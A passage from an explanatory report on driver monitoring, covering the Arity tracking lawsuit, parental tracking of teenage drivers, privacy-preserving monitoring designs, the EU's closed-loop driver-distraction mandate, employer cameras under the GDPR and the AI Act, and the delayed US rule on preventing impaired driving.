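- **Wiretapping:** The federal wiretap law excludes communications from a tracking device, and Daniel accepted that this covers a phone's location data. The claim survived because the code allegedly took other data too, such as how people used their phones.
- **Inaccurate reports:** The drivers say Arity is a consumer reporting agency, so it must follow accuracy rules. Daniel held that reporting a passenger's trip as that person's driving could be misleading enough to break them.
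- **Consent:** The same federal law lets such agencies give reports to insurers without the consumer's permission. Daniel therefore dismissed state claims against Arity that depended on a lack of consent to supplying the reports. By calling Arity a consumer reporting agency, the drivers gained a claim about errors but lost one about consent.
- **Higher premiums:** State regulators approve many insurance rates, and courts generally will not hear claims that an approved rate was too high. For many of the state claims, the drivers can therefore seek only fixed sums set by law, not the extra premium they say they paid.

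The claims for invasion of privacy also survived. Daniel readily found that people can reasonably expect detailed records of their movements to stay private, but he did not decide whether the alleged tracking was "highly offensive", which the drivers must also prove.

### Who can agree for a teenager

All the named plaintiffs had bought car insurance, but a 16-year-old with Life360 usually has not. The teenager may have installed the app because a parent who wanted a family map made it a condition of using the car. In that case, it is possible that neither of them knowingly agreed to what Arity allegedly did.

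American law gives parents wide authority to make such decisions for a minor. The main federal law on children's online privacy requires parental consent before a company collects data from a child under 13, but it does not protect teenagers old enough to drive. It also does not treat a child's interest in privacy as separate from the parent's wishes, which works badly when the parent is the one who wants the data.

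Parents have good reasons to want some of this tracking. During the risky first months of driving alone, no adult is in the car to notice a bad habit. Parents often own the car, pay for the insurance and may be liable for some of the damage in a crash. If a teenager does not come home, knowing their location can help parents decide whether to wait, phone a friend or call the police.

The case against continuous tracking is that it covers the rest of a teenager's life as well as their driving. Adolescents learn to manage on their own partly by making decisions that nobody checks. A car has long been one of the few places where they could talk or be alone, away from their parents. Location data can reveal a visit to a sexual health clinic or a support group for gay teenagers before the teenager is ready to discuss it. If a parent is violent or controlling, a live map would make it harder for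 the teenager to get help.

Tracking can also make teenagers less safe. A teenager who wants to hide a trip can leave the phone at a friend's house, and will then have no phone to call for help after a crash.

In most states, a teenager becomes an adult at 18, and a parent can no longer consent for them. A parent who secretly tracks an adult child may break stalking or privacy laws. But the app stays on the phone until someone deletes it, and a student who depends on a parent for a phone, car and insurance may not feel able to do so. An 18-year-old's consent means more if the parent will keep paying for these things even if they refuse to be tracked.

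### What tracking does to trust

The randomised trials with teenagers give parents a good reason to look at driving reports. But neither the Ohio trial nor the NHTSA study of 60 new drivers compared reports with and without location, so they cannot show that a live map makes driving safer. The published Ohio results also do not cover trust or wellbeing.

Research on parenting in general suggests that closer supervision is not always the best way for parents to learn what their teenagers are doing. Many early studies found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents knew where they were and what they were doing, and researchers often took this as a reason for parents to supervise more. Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, questioned that conclusion with a survey of 703 Swedish 14-year-olds and their parents. They found that parents' knowledge came mainly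 from what their children chose to tell them. This openness was more closely linked to low delinquency than the parents' own efforts to find out.

A survey taken at one time cannot show that talking to parents keeps teenagers out of trouble, because teenagers who behave well have less to hide and may find it easier to talk. But the same objection applies to the older studies that seemed to support closer supervision.

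*I Still Haven't Found What I'm Looking For* (Skyler Hawk, Loes Keijsers and colleagues, 2013) followed 497 Dutch adolescents, aged about 13 at the start, and their parents. When adolescents felt that their parents invaded their privacy, the parents tended to report knowing less about them a year later. For mothers, adolescents' greater secrecy helped to explain the link. Following the same families makes it clearer which change came first, although a worsening relationship could have led to both the snooping and the secrecy.

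Neither study tested a location app, and both involved adolescents too young to drive. Location sharing that a 17-year-old has agreed to may feel very different from having a parent search their bedroom. The results are most relevant to parents who track secretly or against the teenager's wishes, because that is more likely to feel like an invasion.

Comparing tracked and untracked teenagers would not show whether tracking helps or harms them. Some parents begin tracking after a teenager has lied or crashed, which would make tracking look harmful. Close families who already tell each other everything also use it, and they would make it look beneficial. A better study would give every family the same driving reports and randomly assign half the families a live map as well. It could then compare the two groups of teenagers on their driving, how much they told their parents, and how they felt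 about being watched.

### What people say they would accept

Ehsani, Michael and colleagues surveyed 2,245 American adults in 2022 for *Prevalence and Use of Driver Monitoring Systems*. About one in five had used a monitoring system, most of them for cheaper insurance. Of all those surveyed, 77% said they would be likely to use one if it reduced their risk of a crash, and 80% if it lowered their premium.

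People often accept less in practice than they do in a survey, as the low take-up in Jin and Vasserman's study suggests.

Ehsani and colleagues conclude that privacy appears to matter less than safety or money, because only 46% said that keeping their information secure would make them more likely to use a system. But in the questions about safety and money, people said whether they would be likely to use a system, while in the privacy question they said whether security would make them *more* likely to use one. Someone who was already willing, or who would refuse under any conditions, could truthfully answer that security made no difference. The percentages therefore do not show that people care less about privacy.

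The survey left out everyone under 18 and does not give separate results for young adults. Sezgin and Lin describe interviews in which teenagers expressed mixed views, which need not be contradictory. A teenager may be glad of proof that they were driving carefully and still object to a parent knowing which house they drove to.

Of the adults who had used a monitoring system, 38% rarely or never looked at the data and another 13% had no access to it. Parents may pay more attention to a teenager's driving than adults do to their own, though.

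### Designs that reveal less

Families can get much of the safety information without a permanent map. The main options involve different compromises:

| Design | What the parent sees | What the parent could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly summary | Speeding, hard braking and phone use, without places or routes | Whether a particular road explains the events |
| Serious-event alerts | A crash or very high speed, with location only after a crash | A gradual build-up of smaller risks |
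| Location on request | One location, with a notice to the teenager that the parent looked | A teenager who has switched the phone off |
| Limits in the car | Nothing, or a report on the car's screen | Driving in other cars |

A weekly summary is probably the best starting point for most families. It gives a parent something specific to discuss and is closer than a live map to what the trials tested. The phone can use its location to check speed limits without sending that location to the parent. A teenager who wants to explain a hard stop could choose to share that trip's route.

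Alerts for every event would be tiresome. At the Ohio control group's rate, a teenager who drove 100 miles a week would generate about ten alerts a week. Parents may begin to ignore them or start arguments over sensible stops. An immediate alert is more useful for a crash, when a parent can act on it.

An agreed end date would make tracking easier for a teenager to accept. New drivers' crashes fall substantially over their first 18 months, so a family could agree to end monitoring after that period, or on the teenager's 18th birthday if that comes first. Parents could stop seeing the teenager's location much earlier, perhaps after the first few months.

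Ending all monitoring at once may be a mistake, since the improvement in the *Driver Coach Study* did not last after the feedback ended. A family could instead move from weekly summaries to monthly ones, then stop if the teenager's driving stays steady. The prospect of an end to monitoring gives the teenager a reason to drive well.

When a parent stops tracking a teenager, the family also needs to end the company's access. If the parent stops looking at the map but leaves the app on the teenager's phone, the app may continue to collect location data and share it with other companies. Deleting the app stops further collection, but the teenager may still have to ask each company that received the data to delete its copy.

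## Mandatory driver monitoring in Europe and the delayed American rule

Since 7 July 2026, almost every new car, van, truck and bus registered in the European Union must have a system that warns drivers when they look away from the road for too long. The system has to work without reporting to a parent, an employer or an insurer. The United States passed a more ambitious law in 2021 calling for cars that stop drunk people from driving, but its road safety agency, NHTSA, has not yet written the rule that would put the law into effect.

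### What the car has to detect

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires driver monitoring. The requirement has applied to newly approved models since July 2024 and now covers all new vehicles, but owners of older vehicles do not have to add monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) gives small-series and special-purpose vehicles until July 2028 to comply.

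The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023) set out the technical rules. The system times how long the driver looks at an area that starts roughly 30 degrees below eye level and includes the driver's lap, the gear lever and the lower dashboard. The area excludes the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side.

| Speed | Longest look before a warning | Distance covered in that time |
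|---|---|---|
| 20 to 49 km/h | 6 seconds | 33 m at 20 km/h, 82 m at 49 km/h |
| 50 km/h or more | 3.5 seconds | 49 m at 50 km/h, 126 m at 130 km/h |

Carmakers may allow another 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions they have declared in advance. The warning must combine a visual signal with a sound or a vibration. Depending on the model, drivers can switch off the warning or the whole system, but it turns back on when they next start the vehicle.

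These limits are stricter than Samsara's default of nine seconds, but they leave large gaps. If a phone is in the driver's lap, 40 cm in front of the eyes and 50 cm below them, the driver looks down at about 51 degrees, which starts the timer. If the phone is in a holder 80 cm ahead and 25 cm down, the angle is only 17 degrees, so the driver could read messages without setting off the required warning. The system also times each look separately, so a driver who looks down for three seconds, up for one and down for another three may never hear a warning, although carmakers can add stricter warnings. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, called the draft rules "weak" in a letter to the Commission (ETSC (2023)).

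Before a vehicle model is approved, testers ask a driver to stare at up to 14 places in the cabin, such as each knee and the infotainment screen, at lower and higher speeds. The system fails if it misses the same place in the first test and two retests. One test driver is enough, and by default that driver has no glasses, hat or beard. Carmakers must separately submit evidence that the system works for a representative part of the driving population, but they do not have to publish it.

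Like the dash camera benchmark, the approval test does not count false alerts during ordinary driving. The rules require carmakers to minimise false alerts but set no maximum. Reviewers have already complained about them, and n-tv's *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (2026) reports that testers found the beeping annoying. A driver who gets too many false alerts can switch the system off at the start of every trip.

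It is too early to know whether the rule has reduced crashes. Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* credits driver monitoring with a projected 25,000 lives saved by 2038, but the Commission's projection covers its whole package of vehicle safety measures, including automatic braking. The Commission must report by July 2027 on how the package is working. The regulation specifically requires it to study the error rate of speed-limit assistance, but not of distraction warnings.

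### A warning without a recording

The European regulation bars distraction and drowsiness systems from continuously recording or keeping data beyond what they need to work. The systems must delete the data immediately after processing, and third parties may not have access to it at any time. The regulation does not require any car to transmit video. Some press accounts nevertheless give the impression that European cars must now film drivers for somebody else to watch. Reason wrote that the regulation requires cars "to spy on their passengers", although the same article quotes the rule that the equipment must operate as a closed loop.

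The technical rules also forbid the system from identifying the driver. Collision Repair Mag's *Eyes On* notes that the law does not require a driver-facing camera, though CTIF, an international firefighters' association, says most systems use one.

A camera can produce a warning without saving any video. One way to do it is as follows:

1. An infrared lamp lights the driver's face, and the camera takes 30 pictures a second.
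2. Software finds the head and eyes in each picture and estimates the direction of gaze as two angles, such as 5 degrees left and 50 degrees down.
3. The next picture overwrites the last one in temporary memory, so only the angles remain.
4. If the angles fall in the timed area, the software adds a thirtieth of a second to a timer. When the driver looks back at the road, it resets the timer to zero.
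5. If the timer reaches 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, the software sends the dashboard a signal to warn the driver.

By then the camera has taken 105 pictures and kept none of them. GM's first Super Cruise cars, which steer themselves on some roads while the driver watches, worked in a similar way. Charles Green, a retired engineer who helped create the system, said in Consumer Reports' *How Driver Monitoring Systems Can Protect Drivers and Their Privacy* that the camera output only whether the driver was looking at the road. To his knowledge, nobody could get images of the driver out of the car.

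An employer's add-on camera may analyse the face in the same way, but it uses the result differently. Samsara's, for example, uploads a clip that a supervisor can use for coaching or discipline and that lawyers can demand after a crash.

Europe's design leaves out coaching with video clips, the part of fleet monitoring with the best evidence. But a warning triggered when the driver looks away from the road may work better than the lights in the NIOSH trial, which responded only to harsh manoeuvres. And a false warning merely irritates the driver, because no manager or insurer receives it.

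### Later uses, and how to check for them

Even data-protection advocates are satisfied with the mandate, according to n-tv, but others doubt that anyone will enforce the closed loop. The Drive argues that requiring a closed loop is very different from enforcing one, and Carscoops reports complaints that regulators have set up no independent audits.

The regulation also does not define "closed loop". Carscoops repeats a report, which it traces to the Belgian broadcaster VRT, that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on secure external servers. This third-hand account may confuse the required system with another feature. If it is accurate, Volvo would have to explain how processing data outside the car meets the closed-loop requirement.

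A more likely risk is that carmakers will use the same camera for other purposes. The ban on identifying drivers applies to the distraction system and does not clearly cover a separate feature that uses its camera. Subaru already uses its monitoring camera to recognise the driver and adjust the seat. Tesla's cabin camera can send video to the company if the owner agrees. Chelsey Colbert, a privacy lawyer quoted by Consumer Reports, warned that even eye-tracking data can give clues to someone's age, body weight or emotional state. Such features would still have to comply with general data-protection law, but a driver could accept one by pressing a button during setup, as GM's customers did with Smart Driver.

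CBT News fears that insurers will gain more detailed information about drivers. The mandate gives them none, but even if a car's camera keeps its data private, other equipment in the car can still share data. Soon after the 2021 American law passed, GM told Consumer Reports that its driver-monitoring systems sent no data outside the vehicle. That may have been true, but GM was then selling records of hard braking and speeding that it had collected through other equipment in its cars.

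Approval authorities must confirm that each system meets the technical rules, including those on privacy, but the rules describe no test for data leaving the car. They could add one in which testers drive with the camera covered, then with a driver who keeps looking down, and compare how much data the car sends. Even low-quality video at one megabit per second would add about 450 MB an hour, which would be easy to notice.

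A short message that the driver was distracted at 2:14 pm would be much harder to find, because it could fit in a few bytes of encrypted traffic. To rule out such a message, testers would need to inspect the software and read the car's memory after a drive. They would also have to repeat this after major software updates, because a carmaker can change how an approved system works without changing the camera. Periodic roadworthiness tests can already include a check of the system's software integrity, if the necessary data is available from the vehicle. Publishing the results would let buyers see whether the promise had been tested.

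The European rule may spread to other countries. In March 2026 the United Nations forum that writes shared vehicle standards adopted a version of it, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Countries that adopt the warning requirement without the limits on data would have a quite different system.

### When an employer adds a camera

The vehicle regulation does not stop a haulage company from fitting its own camera next to the built-in one. That camera falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data.

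An employee's signed consent form will rarely provide a legal basis for monitoring under the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers freely given consent unlikely between employer and employee because a worker may fear the consequences of refusing. Illinois law, by contrast, lets an employer make signing a consent form a condition of the job.

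Most employers would have to rely instead on their "legitimate interests", such as preventing crashes. They must show that the monitoring is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably achieve the same aim. It must also be proportionate, meaning that the harm to drivers' privacy does not outweigh the benefit. Before filming drivers' faces to detect phone use, a company would have to consider software that locks the phone while the truck is moving. If it still wanted video, it could save only short clips of likely phone use, leave out sound, restrict who can watch, and delete the clips after coaching.

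Europe's privacy regulators applied this reasoning to in-cab cameras in a joint 2017 opinion on data processing at work. They considered a transport company that puts a camera with a microphone in every cab and keeps the recording whenever a driver brakes suddenly or swerves. The company wants to improve its employees' driving and argues that safety gives it a legitimate interest. Its camera system is very close to the DriveCam system that Hickman and Hanowski tested.

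The regulators accepted that safety mattered but concluded that the company's interest did not override the drivers' rights. They considered continuous monitoring by such cameras a serious interference with privacy and suggested less intrusive alternatives, including equipment that blocks phone use, automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings. They also objected that the cameras would probably record other people, such as pedestrians.

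The opinion concerns an invented company and does not bind courts. It also overstates how well the alternatives work as substitutes. Automatic braking does not prevent unfastened seat belts or rolling stops, both common in the NIOSH trial. An employer with evidence of such problems, and a narrower system than the one in the example, would have a better case. But the case for an extra camera to detect distraction has weakened since July 2026. New trucks now come with a distraction warning that uploads nothing, so an employer has to explain why that is not enough.

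In some countries the employer also needs the workforce's agreement. German law gives a company's works council, which employees elect to represent them, a say over any technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the employer and the council can't agree on a camera, a conciliation board decides. In Italy an employer generally needs an agreement with worker representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate.

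A works council can bargain over the terms of monitoring, which Amazon's drivers could not do. In December 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that workplace agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements, including that data processing be necessary, so a council cannot waive drivers' privacy rights. Many small haulage companies have no works council, so their drivers depend on the regulators.

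### Fatigue, emotions and the AI Act

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act of 2024 has banned AI systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's introductory text counts anger, sadness and excitement as emotions, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue, and it cites detecting tiredness in professional drivers as an example of the exclusion. The ban therefore allows a fleet to use a camera to detect drowsiness, but not to rate how cheerful a delivery driver looks.

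The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when employers use it to monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour, which would normally cover a fatigue camera that feeds a driving score. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, follow its maker's instructions, and assign trained people to oversee it. A built-in alert that only the driver hears would not normally fall into this category, because it does not evaluate the driver for an employer.

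The Act originally required these high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as worker monitoring, so employers should check the amended text before relying on the August date. The proposed delay did not affect the GDPR or the existing ban on emotion recognition at work.

Vehicle safety systems are regulated separately. The AI Act amended the 2019 vehicle regulation so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles. The amendment does not mention the ordinary distraction warning, which remains subject to the vehicle rules.

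### Why the American rule is late

The American mandate addresses drunk and impaired driving and has much more serious consequences for the driver. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure law requires technology that passively detects impairment, or a blood alcohol level above the legal limit, and then prevents or limits driving. "Passively" means the driver does not have to do anything, such as blow into a tube. NHTSA's February 2026 report to Congress, *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology*, counts 12,429 deaths in 2023 in crashes involving a driver over the limit, about 30% of all road deaths. According to Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has estimated that technology to stop drunk drivers could save more than 9,000 lives a year.

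NHTSA was supposed to issue the rule by November 2024. It gives three main reasons for the delay:

- **Detection:** NHTSA found no product on sale that detects alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. Breath and touch sensors are still in development, and most driver-facing cameras look for drowsiness or inattention. An NHTSA notice from January 2024 adds that it is hard to tell one kind of impairment from another.
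- **Testing:** A federal standard needs an objective test that a carmaker can be sure of passing. NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates the breath of a drunk person, but no production car has a built-in breath or touch sensor to test with it.
- **Response:** A car can refuse to start, but it is much harder to decide what should happen if the system detects impairment on a motorway. Stopping in the lane could cause a crash.

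NHTSA also warns that, because Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of mistakes. It does not explain how it reached that range, which is too low if the error rate applies to every trip. In that case, 0.1% of 227 billion trips would be 227 million mistakes a year, or about 620,000 a day, which would strengthen NHTSA's argument.

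NHTSA's total combines sober drivers the system stops and drunk drivers it misses. The report also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver. The table assumes that the system detects 99.9% of impaired drivers and shows how the results change with its accuracy on sober drivers.

| Sober trips correctly allowed | Sober trips wrongly stopped per year | Share of stops that are correct |
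|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 227 million | 36% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 85% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 98% |

At 99.9%, nearly two-thirds of the drivers stopped would be sober. Some drivers would probably be wrongly stopped more often than others. Someone whose medical condition makes their eyes or movements resemble a drunk person's might repeatedly be unable to start the car. Nandita Sampath, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, argues that drivers need a way to contest such decisions. It would have to work immediately to help someone trying to reach a hospital.

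A rule could be useful without a perfect detector. A system that only warned the driver could tolerate far more errors, as the European one does, but it would not stop a drunk driver who ignored it or meet the American law's requirement to prevent or limit driving. Another option would be to restrict driving only at alcohol levels well above the legal limit, where detection should be easier. But if a system relies on measuring alcohol, the law requires it to act on any reading above the limit.

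Section 24220 has no equivalent of Europe's closed-loop rule, and NHTSA lists privacy among the issues it still has to address. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch", although the law does not require that cars can be stopped remotely. Hoodline (2026) reports that the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 in January 2026 against cutting off money for the rule.

Monitoring is very unlikely to be mandatory in new American cars by 2027, although Carscoops tells drivers to expect it. The law lets NHTSA extend its deadline for the rule by up to three years, to November 2027, and Reason reports that the agency now aims to finish the rule that year. Carmakers would then get time to prepare. In June 2026 NHTSA was still asking for comments on a plan to study a prototype that would combine gaze, heart rate and the car's movements, and the timeline section of its report to Congress gives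 no date.
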